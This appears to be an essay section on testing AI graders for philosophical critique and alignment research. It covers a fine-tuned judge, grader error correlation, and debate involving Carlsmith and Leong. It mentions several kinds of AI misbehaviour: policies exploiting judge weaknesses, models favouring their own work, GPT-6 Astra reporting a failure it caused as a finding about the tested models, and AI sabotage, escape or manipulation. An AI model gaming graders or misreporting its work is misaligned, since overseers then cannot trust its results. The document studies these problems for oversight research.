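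*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies this check to philosophy, where there is almost nothing to compare a grader with except expert judgement. It uses data from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which contains short arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics, and critiques of them. Experts rated 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the attacked point is and how well the attack succeeds, and gave each an overall score.

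One of the arguments is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated it at 0.9. A better critique is that calling all her beliefs true already endorses her moral views. The same experts rated this one at 0.95, 1 and 1.

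The judge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. It rates a critique without reasoning first, because the experts had recorded many scores but few reasons for it to imitate. It assigns a probability $p_k$ to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the weighted average, $\sum_k k\,p_k$.

Training only this average to match the expert's score would let the judge put half its probability on 0 and half on 9 for a middling critique. The researchers instead spread the target over the digits near the expert's rating $h$ (here on the same 0 to 9 scale) in a bell curve of width $s$, and minimised

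$$-\sum_{k=0}^{9} t_k \log p_k, \qquad t_k \propto e^{-(k-h)^2/2s^2}$$

so that a near miss costs much less than a wild one.

The judge's error on an argument is an average over all pairs of critiques of that argument. A pair that the judge ranks in the same order as the expert adds nothing, and a pair in the wrong order adds the difference between the expert's two scores. If an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, swapping the top two gives an error of about 0.03, while swapping the lower two gives 0.23. The error therefore rises much more when the judge ranks a bad critique above a good one than when it swaps two good ones.

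The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and fine-tuning reduced the error in all five. It closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve. The longer run used only 262 critiques, so this is a large gain from a small amount of expert work, but the researchers tried the longer training on only one split.

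Most of the improvement came from weak critiques, as one of the test sets shows:

| Critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. The dataset also contributes, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included model-written critiques that earlier model judges had disagreed about or been fooled by. In either case, the trained judge might have learned only to penalize text that sounds like a language model.

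To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage on the reworded versions. On the translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. But in the division with longer training, its error was 0.055, almost as low as in English.

This rules out memorised wording, but it is weaker evidence against reliance on style than it seems. The original model also gave reworded critiques nearly the same scores as before, so whatever caused its errors must have survived rewording too. That could be the substance, the length or the way a critique is organised. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, and a judge could learn that pattern without following the arguments. Pairs like the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia would make a better test because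 they are similar in style but differ in whether the objection works.

The expert ratings also come mostly from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. She rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges, which could have moved some of her ratings towards theirs. Nobody has yet trained a policy against the new judge, and the researchers expect such a policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Once a policy stops writing junk, the judge would also need to rank decent critiques, and there is much less evidence that it can.

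### A second judge

Suppose the grader and a second judge each approve 10% of bad comments. Training makes the assistant write more of the bad comments that the grader approves. The second judge will reject 90% of those comments if its mistakes are independent of the grader's, but none if it makes the same mistakes. In the latter case, the foundation will see the two judges agree perfectly. Before relying on a second judge, the foundation should test it on the grader's known mistakes, because its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it shares them.

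Withholding information can help to separate the two, as when judges without the rubric reversed the verdict on medical answers. Using the same model to write and judge comments makes them harder to separate. A model that missed a flaw when writing a comment is likely to miss it again when judging the comment, even if it doesn't recognise its own style. Greater ability doesn't seem to help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that being more capable doesn't reduce a model's preference for its own work and can increase it.

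A standard set by people can reveal shortcomings that don't show up in benchmark scores. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch set that standard for its own purposes, so another employer might accept less.

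A judge can also be right about which of two systems is better and badly wrong about how good they are. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people decide whether a client would accept each result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these people with an AI agent that opens the files and judges them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it matched the human acceptance rate for four older models, about 3%. For two newer models it was far too generous:

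| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same computer skills that the agents lack. The foundation could use a judge like this to choose between two versions of its assistant, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether either version is ready for applicants.

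### Waiting for outcomes

The foundation could also randomly assign authors to receive comments from either the assistant or a reviewer, then compare how their projects turn out. Whether an experiment replicates, for example, doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Random assignment matters because authors who choose to follow good advice may be better researchers anyway.

Such a trial would have to be large. If half of the projects normally succeed and better advice raises that to 55%, the foundation would need nearly 1,600 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 390 per group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. The assistant that gave the advice would also be several versions out of date by the time the projects finished.

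The outcome can itself be a bad proxy. The assistant could raise the success rate by persuading authors to attempt easier projects. The foundation would also have to measure ambition, which again requires expert judgement.

### The dispute over philosophy and alignment research

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is an example. Much of the strategy for making AI safe is conceptual, and researchers disagree about whether human examples and judgements can train an AI system to do this work well.

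One critic argues that training a system to be plausible gives little assurance that what it says is true. People who start out confused can end up convinced of incompatible philosophies, depending on where they begin, as the differences between analytic, continental and non-Western traditions suggest. These philosophies can't all be true, so convincing thoughtful people isn't enough to show that a view is correct. The critic would train the system in some other way and use plausibility only to detect errors, much as a developer checks a system with a second judge that wasn't used in training.

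The objection is strongest against rewarding conclusions. Cooper and colleagues reply that people can often agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. For example, although nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is true, its supporters and opponents can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is reasonable in general, but irrelevant if the speaker has limited the theory to finite cases. The near-identical ratings of the Aunt Dahlia critiques fit this reply, though that example depends on logic, and other philosophical disputes are less clear-cut.

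To test how far the reply holds, researchers could take copies of a model that start from opposing philosophical positions and train each one against the same judge. If every copy earned high scores by defending its original position, the judge would be rewarding skilful advocacy. If the copies' views moved closer together, that would be some evidence that the judge tracks something beyond persuasion, but only if judges trained on experts from other traditions moved them in the same direction.

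Critics also object that a system trained on human examples will repeat human errors. This objection mainly concerns errors that experts all share, because a learned reward can average out mistakes they make separately. Researchers could test it by training a model only on texts and expert judgements from before somebody found the flaw in a widely accepted argument, then checking whether the model finds the flaw. Success on several such cases would be strong evidence against the objection.

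A researcher can usually check a system's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but can't check a claim that nothing is missing without already knowing everything that could be. A judge trained on critiques learns to score the objections it is shown, so its data never includes cases where the system raised none. Developers could measure how often a system misses gaps by giving it papers with gaps that experts have found but not published, and counting how many it finds.

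Another reply is to train for truth-seeking directly, in environments where good philosophical thinking helps a model succeed at something measurable, and hope that the skill carries over. Cooper and colleagues found some evidence that it does, since generally stronger models were also better at rating critiques. Letting models reason at length usually didn't help in their tests, which is slight evidence against this approach, because training on verifiable tasks improves reasoning most. However, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did better with reasoning in the judge experiment, with an error of 0.050 compared with 0.065 without it. The argument is still incomplete for ethics, because a model with bad values can succeed at most measurable tasks. It would help to know whether training on verifiable tasks alone improves a model's moral arguments as much as its arguments about logic.

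Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks this difficulty affects less of alignment research than people fear. Much of the field runs experiments, as biology and computer science do, and he expects companies to work out how to evaluate such research because they also want to automate other sciences. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, since people could test its predictions. Researchers can partly check even forecasts about AI by grading shorter-term predictions made with the same method. He concedes that philosophy never gets such feedback, and his argument assumes that the AI systems aren't deliberately sabotaging the research.

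A commenter replied that experiments need conceptual judgement as well. Some sources report that brain cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals in about one millisecond, and others report ten. Repeating the measurements wouldn't settle this, because both numbers can be reproduced. The commenter believes the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Carlsmith answered that an experiment can test this explanation once somebody suggests it. That seems right, but nobody can design the experiment until somebody has thought of the explanation.

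AI systems do make this kind of mistake. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text for their answers. The models returned no answer in 22% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about their abilities. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test on Cooper and colleagues' dataset, where most of one model's responses ran out of space in the middle of their reasoning. The researchers noticed, raised the limit and ran the test again. Carlsmith's optimism would have more support if AI systems learned to catch such errors from experimental feedback alone, while his critic's position would look stronger if they kept misreading experiments even as their scores on defined metrics rose.

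In philosophy, Carlsmith questions whether differing from an objective standard is the right worry. He describes philosophy partly as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, an AI system far more capable than humans might have ways of influencing people that nobody has considered, and it would have to decide which count as manipulation. There may be no objectively correct answer, but people still care how the system decides. Carlsmith wants it to reason in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. Learning from human examples would then be part of the goal, and a human habit would count as an error only if people would reject it after thinking further.

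This weakens the objection about inherited errors but doesn't supply the missing measure, because nobody has a record of what people would endorse after enough reflection. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might also reach different answers after reflecting. Researchers could approximate reflection by giving people more time and the best opposing arguments, and then check whether a judge trained on their first opinions predicts their later ones. Cooper and colleagues keep both the original and the revised ratings when experts change their minds, so a small test of this kind is already possible. If later opinions depended mainly on the order in which people heard the arguments, "what humans would endorse" would be too unstable to use as a target.

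Carlsmith also thinks developers can postpone much of this. A system can recognise without subtle philosophy that killing people or escaping its developers' control is unacceptable, and systems safe in these ways could help with the harder questions. He makes an exception for manipulation, because the systems that help might already be capable of it.

In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong proposes imitating particular people whom the developer considers wise, with a separate model for each. Whether a certain philosopher would give some advice is much easier to check than whether the advice is wise, because the developer can ask the philosopher. If the person has died, the developer can hold back part of their writing from training and test the model against it. Leong also expects users to trust these advisers less blindly, because users will see them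 disagree.

Asking the philosopher tests only whether the copy is faithful. The developer already judged the philosopher's wisdom when choosing whom to imitate. Leong accepts that this choice is subjective but argues that the usual approach also involves a subjective choice of raters, which is just less visible. He also concedes that the wisest people may refuse to take part, that good data will be hard to get and that even wise people may be very inconsistent, and he calls his assessments "hot-takes".

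The approach would gain support if each copy predicted its philosopher's answers to new kinds of questions, and if people who consulted the copies were still glad of their decisions years later. The philosophers should answer before they see their copies' answers, because reading a fluent answer might convince them that they agree with it.
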